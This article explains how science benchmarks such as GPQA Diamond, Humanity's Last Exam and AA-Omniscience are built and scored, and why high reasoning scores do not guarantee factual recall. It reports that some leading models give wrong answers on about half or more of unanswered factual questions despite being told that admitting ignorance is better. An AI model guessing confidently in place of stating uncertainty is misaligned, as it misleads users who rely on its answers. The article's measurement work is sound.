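# Scientific accuracy of large language models: why strong reasoning scores do not guarantee factual correctness

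## What science question benchmarks test

Developers measure how well large language models handle science mostly by giving them exam questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. A standard one for science is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and seven colleagues released in November 2023. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and people with advanced training in those fields get many of them wrong. Models initially got many wrong too. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest part, the "Diamond" set, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The top score on the same set is 96.3%, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard maintained by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

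How well a score like that reflects the model's scientific accuracy depends on what the questions require and how the model produces its answers.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than a list of facts. Training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in a text, which is a short word or a fragment of a word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Researchers call the facts a model can produce this way, from its weights alone, parametric knowledge. A closed-book test allows no search, documents or other tools, so the model can rely only on parametric knowledge.

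The same model can answer differently on two tries because of the picking step. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A program that samples in proportion will write the first token six times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Once a single token differs, the model computes everything after it from a different text, so the final answer can differ even though the weights have not changed.

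Benchmark runs usually involve some of this randomness. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran commercial models at a temperature of 1, which OpenAI requires for its reasoning models. They used 0.6 for the small reasoning models they had trained, because such models can get stuck repeating text under greedy decoding.

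### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early example, o1. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes successful outputs more likely. The company reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

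A model produces a reasoning trace by the mechanism described above, using more tokens. Each intermediate result it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next step. A closed-book trace adds no outside information, however long it is.

Developers often let users choose how much reasoning a model does, and the benefit varies widely between models. When Li and colleagues switched OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high effort, its GPQA score rose from 63.4% to 73.9% and its average cost per question rose about eightfold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve with the same change (80.1% at low effort, 79.5% at high), although its costs rose almost twelvefold.

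### How experts wrote and checked GPQA

The main GPQA set has 448 questions, written by specialists in the three sciences. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* has the most often quoted figures for human performance. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

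If people guess at random among the four options when they do not know the answer, a score of 34% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers. The experts' 65% corresponds to knowing about 53%.

"Google-proof" means that the second group, clever outsiders with a search engine and half an hour, usually cannot find the answer. Such a question may not require long reasoning. An outsider may not know which terms to look up, or may be unable to tell a correct page from a misleading one, while a specialist remembers the relevant fact. The test for being Google-proof therefore selects questions that need expertise, which partly consists of knowing facts.

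GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA. It is usually described as keeping only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong. This removes questions that are easy for everyone. It also removes many questions that may be faulty, since two experts are unlikely to match a wrong answer key by accident, though some faulty ones remain.

### Why the expert score differs between sources

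Reported scores for human experts on GPQA include 65%, about 70%, 74% and 81%. These are different measurements, and writers often attribute them to the wrong set of questions or the wrong group of people.

The original experts' scores of 65% and 74% are for GPQA as a whole, but Artificial Analysis presents the 65%, along with the outsiders' 34%, as scores on the Diamond set. The figure of about 70% comes from experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 to answer the Diamond questions for comparison with o1. A *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* put their score at just under 70%. Later papers get this origin wrong. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues credit a 70% expert baseline to GPQA's authors, although the number almost certainly came from OpenAI, where Wang's team works.

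Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the highest figure, 81.2%, as the expert validators' score on Diamond. This is higher than 65% because the people who assembled Diamond chose questions that these same validators had tended to get right. If both validators had answered every Diamond question correctly, as the usual description says, their score would be 100%. An average of 81.2% implies that one of the two was wrong on roughly 75 of the 198 questions, so the selection rule must have been looser than that. It probably disregarded errors that an expert later acknowledged, as the 74% figure does.

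OpenAI's recruits played no part in choosing the questions, so their score of about 70% is the fairest of these numbers for comparing a model with a specialist who is seeing the Diamond set for the first time. The choice of baseline used to matter. OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on Diamond, with 77.3% on a single try, while Stanford HAI, using a baseline of 81.2%, says the first was OpenAI's later model o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024. Each claim is correct for the baseline it uses, and today's best models score well above both baselines. OpenAI also cautioned that beating the experts showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, and that caution still applies.

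### Facts and steps

A model can answer a recall question once it retrieves one specific fact. A reasoning question requires several steps of inference even after the model has the relevant facts. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two solutions to chemistry problems.

In the multi-step problem, a mistake at any step makes the result wrong. The problem starts from 49 grams of potassium chlorate, which releases oxygen when it decomposes. The solver has to write the balanced equation (2 KClO₃ → 2 KCl + 3 O₂) and convert grams to moles, the chemist's unit for counting particles. At about 122.5 grams per mole, 49 grams is 0.4 moles, which yield 0.6 moles of oxygen. Next the solver must identify an unnamed metal from two clues: it is abundant in the Earth's crust, and it is amphoteric, meaning it reacts with both acids and bases. That points to aluminium, whose molar mass of 27 grams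 per mole is used to calculate the next quantity.

The other problem asks which of four molecules has C3h symmetry. A molecule of this type looks the same after a third of a turn around an axis and has a mirror plane at right angles to that axis, but no mirror planes running along it. The solution is to recall the shape of each molecule and eliminate those that do not fit. Li and colleagues class this problem as mostly recall.

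Both examples mix recall and reasoning. The potassium chlorate problem requires several facts, including the equation, the molar masses and the properties of aluminium, and a solver who lacks any one of them cannot finish it. A chemist might also object to the label on the symmetry problem, since working out the symmetry of an unfamiliar molecule takes some mental rotation. A fragment of the first problem, such as "What is the molar mass of potassium chlorate?", needs only a fact.

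Mixtures of this kind are normal in science benchmarks. Li and colleagues assembled a test suite, SciReas, from ten existing benchmarks. They read 20 sample questions from each candidate section and kept the section only if every sample required both outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. They kept 75 of 111 sections, including all of GPQA, and dropped some of the others only because their subjects were too far from mainstream science.

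One GPQA question that they reprint shows how closely knowledge and reasoning can depend on each other. It describes a therapy for a genetic disease in which a short synthetic molecule, a Morpholino, covers part of a gene's RNA copy so that the cell skips a damaged segment. The question asks which of four structures is not involved: a lariat (a loop of discarded RNA), an antisense strand, an R-loop (a hybrid of RNA and DNA) or a polyA tail. Answering requires knowing what each structure is and working out which of them occur as the cell skips the segment and finishes the message. The correct answer is the R-loop. A small model working on this question stated that lariats are absent when the cell's splicing machinery is inhibited. That is generally reasonable, but the therapy blocks the machinery at only one site, and the cell still splices around it. Anyone who applied the statement here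 would wrongly choose the lariat, even though their logic was valid.

The distinction is therefore one of degree, and researchers need a way to measure it. Li and colleagues ran o3-mini and o4-mini on all of SciReas at low and high reasoning effort, and collected the questions that a model got wrong at low effort but right at high effort. A model's weights hold the same facts at both settings, so missing knowledge probably did not cause these low-effort failures. They named the resulting set of 1,260 questions SciReas-Pro. In a sample they checked by hand, they attributed 90% of the low-effort failures to insufficient reasoning.

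The method has weaknesses. Because the models sample their answers, some questions will have gone from wrong to right by luck. The result also depends on the model, since a stronger model may need only a few lines to solve a question that takes o3-mini a long chain of reasoning. Finally, 1,172 of the 1,260 questions contain numbers to compute with, so "reasoning" in this collection largely means calculation.

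OpenAI's published scores for o1 are consistent with this. Its comparison model, GPT-4o, does not produce a long reasoning trace. On the Diamond questions, o1 scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 higher in chemistry and under 8 higher in biology. We would expect this order if physics questions rely more on derivation and biology questions more on remembered detail. The evidence is thin, because the biology percentages correspond to only 19 questions, so one answer changes the score by about five points. The two models may also differ in ways other than their use of a trace.

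GPQA is so mixed that people disagree about what it measures. Stanford HAI lists it under reasoning and describes its questions as requiring multistep logic. Wang and colleagues, arguing for a new benchmark, write that existing science tests often rely on "multiple-choice knowledge questions".

### Four terms for scoring answers

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 20.

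If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20, its **accuracy** is 60%, the share of all questions that it answered correctly. The "I don't know" replies are **abstentions**. A second model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right has the same accuracy but gives 40 wrong answers, twice as many as the first.

**Calibration** is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the first model reported 90% confidence in each of its 80 answers, it was overconfident, because it got only 60 of them (75%) right. Good calibration does not require high accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers.

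**pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 0.6 on every question has an accuracy of 60% and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A model that always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 40 also has an accuracy of 60%, but its pass@5 is still 60% because more tries don't help on questions it always gets wrong.

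Developers also report majority votes, in which the most common of many sampled answers counts as the model's answer. On Diamond, OpenAI found that a vote among 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1% but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%. The *Nature* article reported that o1 scored "78% overall" and 93% in physics, apparently taking the first figure from majority voting and the second from single tries.

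All four terms describe performance on a particular set of questions. When a researcher asks a model for a melting point, a gene's function or the result of an old experiment, the question is closer to pure recall than most GPQA questions and usually doesn't come with four answer options. Does a high score on one kind of question predict correct answers on another?

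## The same models on graduate science and on factual recall

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top GPQA Diamond score, 96.3%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the model correctly answered roughly 62% of a large set of hard, closed-book factual questions. On about half of the others it gave a wrong answer, although its instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong.

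The factual test is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The table pairs its results with GPQA Diamond scores for seven models. The last column gives the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partial or abstentions.

| Model | Factual test reported | GPQA Diamond | AA-Omniscience accuracy | Hallucination rate |
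|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | about 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 95.2% | about 58% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 93.4% | 67% | about 73% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 88.1% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 85.6% | 39% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 76.3% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 72.2% | 16% | 26% |

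Artificial Analysis ran the GPQA test on GPT-6 Astra, and the other GPQA scores come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of 1 September 2026. The two firms' results for the same model can differ by about a percentage point. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 95.3% from Artificial Analysis and 94.4% from Vals AI. Reasoning settings may also differ between the GPQA column and the other columns. Figures with "about" are estimates calculated from other published results with the formula below.

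A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond misses about seven of its 198 questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys, so the test has little room to measure further improvement. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because the top models score too high for the test to separate them. Artificial Analysis included GPQA Diamond in its Intelligence Index, an average over many benchmarks, in 2025 but had dropped it by September 2026.

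Scores on AA-Omniscience are rising quickly but are still short of the maximum. The best accuracy was 39% in November 2025. By early September 2026 it was 67%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The best score on the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from 4.8 to 44 over the same period.

### Humanity's Last Exam

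Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), another widely used test, falls between the two. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because models were getting nearly everything right on older benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to the research group Epoch AI. The questions cover more than 100 subjects, including the humanities, and a quick web search should not be enough to answer them.

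Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had the highest score that Artificial Analysis listed in late August 2026, at 55.5%. Each model gets one attempt per question, and a second language model checks whether its answer matches the key. Artificial Analysis excludes questions with images, leaving 2,158.

HLE mixes recall and reasoning, as GPQA does. Scale AI presents a high score as evidence of expert-level performance on "closed-ended cutting-edge scientific knowledge" but warns that it would not show that a model can do research independently. A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 cleaned-up questions, 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, scores on the two versions are not comparable, partly because HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images.

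### How Artificial Analysis makes and marks its factual questions

Earlier tests of short factual answers relied on people to write the questions. The best known is SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024 and Google researchers later cleaned up as SimpleQA Verified. Writing questions by hand is slow, and a fixed set becomes outdated. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) automated the question writing with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

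The process starts from official documentation and recognised reference works, using the latest versions where possible. The agent turns facts from these into questions with short, exact answers such as a name, a date or a number. It then filters the questions for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, and rewrites or removes the faulty ones. People review the output. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

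Jackson and colleagues give examples of the revision step. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a case the Privy Council decided in 2020. It rejected a question about the date of the last edit to the Python 3.13 documentation, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. Some of the surviving questions are still very specialised. One is about the number of arteries that cross the pelvic brim in adult men, and another is about the county of a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

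Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. The set's difficulty therefore depends partly on how those models performed, which matters a great deal for the comparison with GPQA. Using GPT-5 to write questions adds a smaller complication, because its phrasing may suit related models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using several models to write questions in future.

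The model receives the topic, the question and an instruction to reply with only the answer. It is also instructed to make clear when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt does not include the size of the penalty.

A second model then assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that expresses uncertainty about the value counts as not attempted.

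The grades are not always as clear-cut as this example suggests. One question in the grader's instructions is which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a certain feature. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and the instructions grade "1.5" as incorrect, although "partially correct" would seem to fit. In another example, the model replies that it does not know who proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. The results therefore count some near misses as hallucinations and some replies that contain the right answer as abstentions.

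### The hallucination rate and the Omniscience Index

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The two measures are:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The Index runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each incorrect one, and gives no points for abstentions or partial answers.

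Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or 23.6 on average, so its Index is 60 − 23.6 = 36.4. A second model answers only 50 correctly but has a hallucination rate of 11%. It gives 5.5 wrong answers on average, so its Index is 44.5. The second model scores higher even though it answers fewer questions correctly. Its answers are also more reliable. Leaving partial answers aside, about 90% of its attempts are correct, compared with 72% for the first model.

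If A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the Index is 100 × (A − h(1 − A)), so any one of the three figures can be calculated from the other two. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an Index of 43 in September, so its hallucination rate must have been about 73%. The table's estimate for GPT-6 Astra assumes that its Index at maximum effort was close to the 43 it scored one setting lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is calculated from that estimate and the four-point gain that Artificial Analysis reported between the two models.

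Model rankings depend on the size of the penalty for wrong answers, which is a choice. In the 2025 results, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a better Index than GPT-5 at its high setting, although Haiku's accuracy was 16% and GPT-5's was 39%. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers and Haiku about 22, so their scores were roughly −10 and −6. If each wrong answer subtracted only half a point, an alternative that Jackson and colleagues suggest, GPT-5 would lead with about 14 to Haiku's 5. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. A chemist who checks every figure before using it loses little from a bad guess and may prefer the model that gets more answers right.

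A model that abstained on every question would score zero on the Index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests. No model came close to this; the lowest attempt rate was 42%. The hallucination rate is easier to improve by abstaining, so it should be read alongside accuracy. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with model size, so a very small model probably gets its low rate by declining most questions.

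### How often the leading models guess

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published from the first version, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also changed the Index's name to the Net Score. Most models score lower on the new set, and the firm advises against comparing scores across versions.

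The leading models differ widely in how they handle questions they cannot answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, both at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% in Artificial Analysis' October announcement about Gemini 4 Carbon, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in the November announcement about that model, both at maximum effort.

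The Google models ran at a setting labelled "high" and the other two at "max", so effort could explain part of the difference, but probably not much of it. GPT-6 Astra's Index in September was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, so the extra effort probably didn't change its guessing much. The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret because the questions changed in between.

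Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on the Net Score, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored lower than Carbon because it gave more wrong answers. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 68 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, while Carbon gave about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and abstained or gave partial answers on the other 36.

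A news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), gives a different figure for Carbon and attributes it to a 7 November update of version 1.1. The change of version cannot explain the difference, because the 11% result is also for version 1.1. A different effort setting is not a good explanation either, because a Carbon entry at 4.2% would have ranked second on Artificial Analysis' list of the lowest rates, and the entry in second place was Carbon at 11%.

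Voss most likely gave Carbon the figure for Argon. Argon's published rate is 4%, and Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. That description fits Argon well, since its accuracy can have been no higher than about 48% if it was not among the top three on the Net Score. The right figure for Carbon is 11%. By coincidence, Carbon answered between 4% and 5% of all questions incorrectly, so a reader who took the headline to mean "wrong on 4.2% of questions" would have been nearly right.

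Hallucination rates are also not strictly comparable, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to get right, and these differ between models. Fable 5.1's rate covers the 32% of questions it failed to get right, while Carbon's includes many easier ones that Fable 5.1 got right. A model may be more likely to admit ignorance on some of these questions than on others. The difference in questions could account for a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 11% against 59% on its own.

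### Does the gap show that recall lags behind reasoning?

Fable 5.1 scores 93% on GPQA Diamond and 67% on AA-Omniscience. The 26-point difference does not measure the gap between its reasoning and its recall, because the tests differ in much more than the kind of thinking they require.

The most important difference is probably how the questions were selected. GPQA, created in 2023, uses questions that were hard for people without the right training. Artificial Analysis chose questions that were hard for recent models, then discarded many that had become easy. Selecting questions that models find hard keeps scores down in any subject. The same firm does this with CritPt v2, a reasoning test of 70 research-level physics problems. It removed 30 problems that seven of the most capable models at the time solved in all five attempts, leaving a harder subset of 40. Removing those problems lowers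 scores without any change in the models' ability at physics.

The two tests also lack a common measure of difficulty. GPQA comes with scores for human experts and for outsiders, but Jackson and colleagues tested only models, so no one knows what a doctor would score on the health questions or a lawyer on the legal ones. Since the questions are meant for specialists in 42 topics, any single person would probably score far below 67% on the whole set, and by that standard the best models' recall is very good.

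Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, 65% on AA-Omniscience and 55.5% on HLE. Its lowest score was on HLE, which includes plenty of reasoning. Comparing only the AA-Omniscience and HLE scores might suggest that reasoning was the weaker skill, but that argument would be just as bad.

The two tests also differ in format. A GPQA question offers four options, and Vals AI tells the model to work step by step and "provide the single most likely answer choice", which encourages guessing when the model is unsure. AA-Omniscience offers no options and encourages abstention, so a cautious model loses accuracy on questions it might have got right by guessing. Random guessing explains very little of the gap, because a GPQA score of 96.3% still corresponds to knowing about 95% of the answers after the usual correction for guessing. Options can help in other ways, for example by letting a model rule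 out wrong answers.

The subjects hardly overlap, since the AA-Omniscience total includes tax law, Python libraries and public policy as well as science. Results by domain would be a closer match, but they allow only limited conclusions. A model's total is a poor guide to its rank in science. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was the most reliable model both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement. Claude Opus 4.1, the overall leader, came first in neither. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, was seventh in science and only sixteenth overall.

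These rankings also don't show whether models know science better than law. Artificial Analysis publishes the domain results as a colour chart, with the colours scaled separately within each domain from the worst model to the best. The darkest green in the science column could therefore stand for a much higher or lower score than the same green in the law column. The 67% is an average over all six domains, so accuracy on the science questions could be well above or below it.

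Finally, GPQA blurs the contrast because it tests a mixture of recall and reasoning. One worked example in Vals AI's prompt asks which of four mitochondrial proteins is least likely to carry a mutation from a father to his children. Answering requires two facts: fathers rarely if ever pass on the DNA inside their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and only one of the four proteins, NADH dehydrogenase 2, is encoded by that DNA. The answer follows from them in one short step. Models that score above 90% on such questions can evidently recall a lot of specialised biology.

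These results suggest that the best models can recall most of what GPQA requires and a smaller share of what AA-Omniscience requires. A better comparison of recall and reasoning would hold the other differences between the tests fixed. HLE-Diamond partly does this, since its two halves share a format, a prompt and a marking scheme, and Artificial Analysis reports a score for each. However, one half could still be harder than the other.

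Comparisons between models on the same questions avoid most of these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are about one point apart on GPQA Diamond, but their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience are 92% and 51%. Per 100 factual questions, Sol gives about 39 wrong answers and Astra about 19. Both models had the same questions, instructions and grader, so neither selection nor format can explain the difference.

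GPQA scores partly indicate how much a model knows. Among the four 2025 models in the table, those with higher GPQA scores have equal or higher factual accuracy. The relationship weakens at the top, where Fable 5.1 is three points behind GPT-6 Astra on GPQA but about five ahead on factual accuracy. GPQA scores give almost no information about how often a model guesses. GPT-5 scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on GPQA, but on the factual questions it gave three more correct answers per hundred and 18 more wrong ones.

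## Faulty questions, leaked questions and answer format

Part of the gap between a model's science and recall scores could come from the tests. Answer keys contain errors, published questions can end up in training data, and multiple-choice options help a model that doesn't know the answer.

### Faulty questions in GPQA Diamond

When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the scientifically correct answer loses the point. If a share f of the keys is wrong, a model that correctly answers every question with a valid key scores about 1 − f, plus any points it gains by happening to match wrong keys. This score is the benchmark's ceiling, and differences between models that score above it mean little.

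Experts matched the answer key on 74% of GPQA's unfiltered questions, after discounting mistakes they admitted to, so about a quarter of the questions could be faulty. The Diamond set should be much cleaner, because in most cases two experts had to reach the keyed answer. If 26 of every 100 unfiltered questions are faulty, and two experts guess among the four options on each of those, both would pick the keyed answer one time in 16, so fewer than two of the 26 would pass. If each expert answers about 80% of the 74 sound questions correctly, which is roughly what their overall score of 65% implies, around 47 of those would pass. About 3% of the questions that pass would then be faulty. The true share could be higher, since an expert may share the question writer's misconception.

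Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, found nearly the same share by having specialists review the questions. They divided all 198 among 20 validators, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, and marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question's author. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original checkers had also expressed doubt. However, the validators reviewed a written solution that led to the official answer, and errors are easier to overlook that way than when solving the question from scratch.

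Epoch AI's estimate is higher. According to LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, Epoch AI thinks about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid and at least 90% are valid. LabIndex puts the resulting ceiling at about 95%. This is roughly consistent with the 8% estimate, since a model that guessed on the 16 invalid questions and got the other 182 right would score 94%.

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which is above that ceiling. The score corresponds to about 191 correct answers, so if 16 questions were invalid, the model matched the answer key on at least nine of them, whereas guessing would match four on average. The simplest explanation is that fewer than 16 questions are faulty. If only the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked are faulty, a model could get 191 right without matching the key on any of the faulty questions.

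A model can also answer some faulty questions as the writer intended. One GPQA physics question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although strictly speaking only quantum channels, the processes that change states, have such operators. A physicist can still find the option marked correct by checking which of the four meets the conditions for any valid answer. A model that picks this option may have reasoned the same way, or the answer key may have been in its training data.

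Statistical screening doesn't suggest that GPQA is unusually faulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, relates the chance of a right answer to the ability of the test-taker. A question looks suspicious if stronger models tend to reject the keyed answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used this approach to rank 19,164 questions from several benchmarks. It flagged 874, including six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered. If the flags had been spread evenly across all the questions, GPQA would have had seven or eight. On the flagged GPQA questions, weak models typically guessed, while strong ones chose the same option that the key marked wrong. GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to be tempting, so the key may be wrong or the strong models may have been misled.

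### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has many more faults. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed them while testing its agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. In 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. The two subjects make up about 18% of the exam, or about 450 questions including those with images.

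FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis to check the exam's chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. The 29% is not quite an error rate, because published papers sometimes conflict with each other too. The article also points to a weakness in the exam's original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

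The exam's creators responded with their own check. By September 2025, their revised preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reported that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions in a health-focused subset, or 25% on a stricter count.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the audit with the widest coverage. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and reference solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then made the decision. For repairable questions, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

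The 73% includes questions whose wording and answer may be correct. Some revisions changed only the reference solution, which isn't used in scoring, and the uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge. The change in scores gives a better idea of how many faults matter. Corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. Scores on unchanged questions should differ only by noise, so the changed questions must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only total. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models in the results table.

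About a quarter of the text-only questions had a defect in the question or the answer, though some were only notation errors. One chemistry question gave inconsistent masses for a complex of three protein molecules and three lipids, so it had no solution. With the masses corrected, each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which suggests cardiolipin. Other cases are more debatable, such as a computing question about how often a large model accepts tokens proposed by a "draft" model when the two are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

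The faults also made models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections, because many of its confident answers had been wrongly marked as mistakes.

### Why keeping the questions that models fail collects wrong keys

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, describes how questions were screened. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. Exact-answer questions went forward only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

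A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will almost always keep a question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models answer 85% of the sound ones correctly. About 142 sound questions survive, along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 26%.

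In general, if e is the share of wrong keys among submissions and a is the models' accuracy on sound questions, the share after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Better models increase the share of surviving questions that have wrong answer keys. If the models answered 95% of the sound questions correctly, that share would be just over half. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions, which takes more than a few minutes per question. The filter for GPQA Diamond reduces the share of wrong keys, because it keeps questions on which experts agreed with the key.

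The results of Zhai and colleagues fit this explanation. If the questions they changed had entered the exam because they were hard, models should still have struggled with the corrected versions. Instead, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on them, compared with 43% on the whole corrected exam, and the other six models also did at least as well on these questions as on the whole exam. However, the auditors used model answers to spot suspicious questions and suggest repairs. This may have biased the new answer keys towards models' usual answers, even though human experts made the final decisions.

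Medical questions show a similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues selected 319 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical practice. They chose the questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question, with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the questions (30%), neither clinician chose the answer in the key.

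Some of those 97 keys may be correct. Most of the clinicians worked in the UK, where standard practice can differ, and they could see GPT-4's answer, which at least one of them may have relied on. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. Agreement with the key then rose from 46% to 58% for the clinician who had answered every question.

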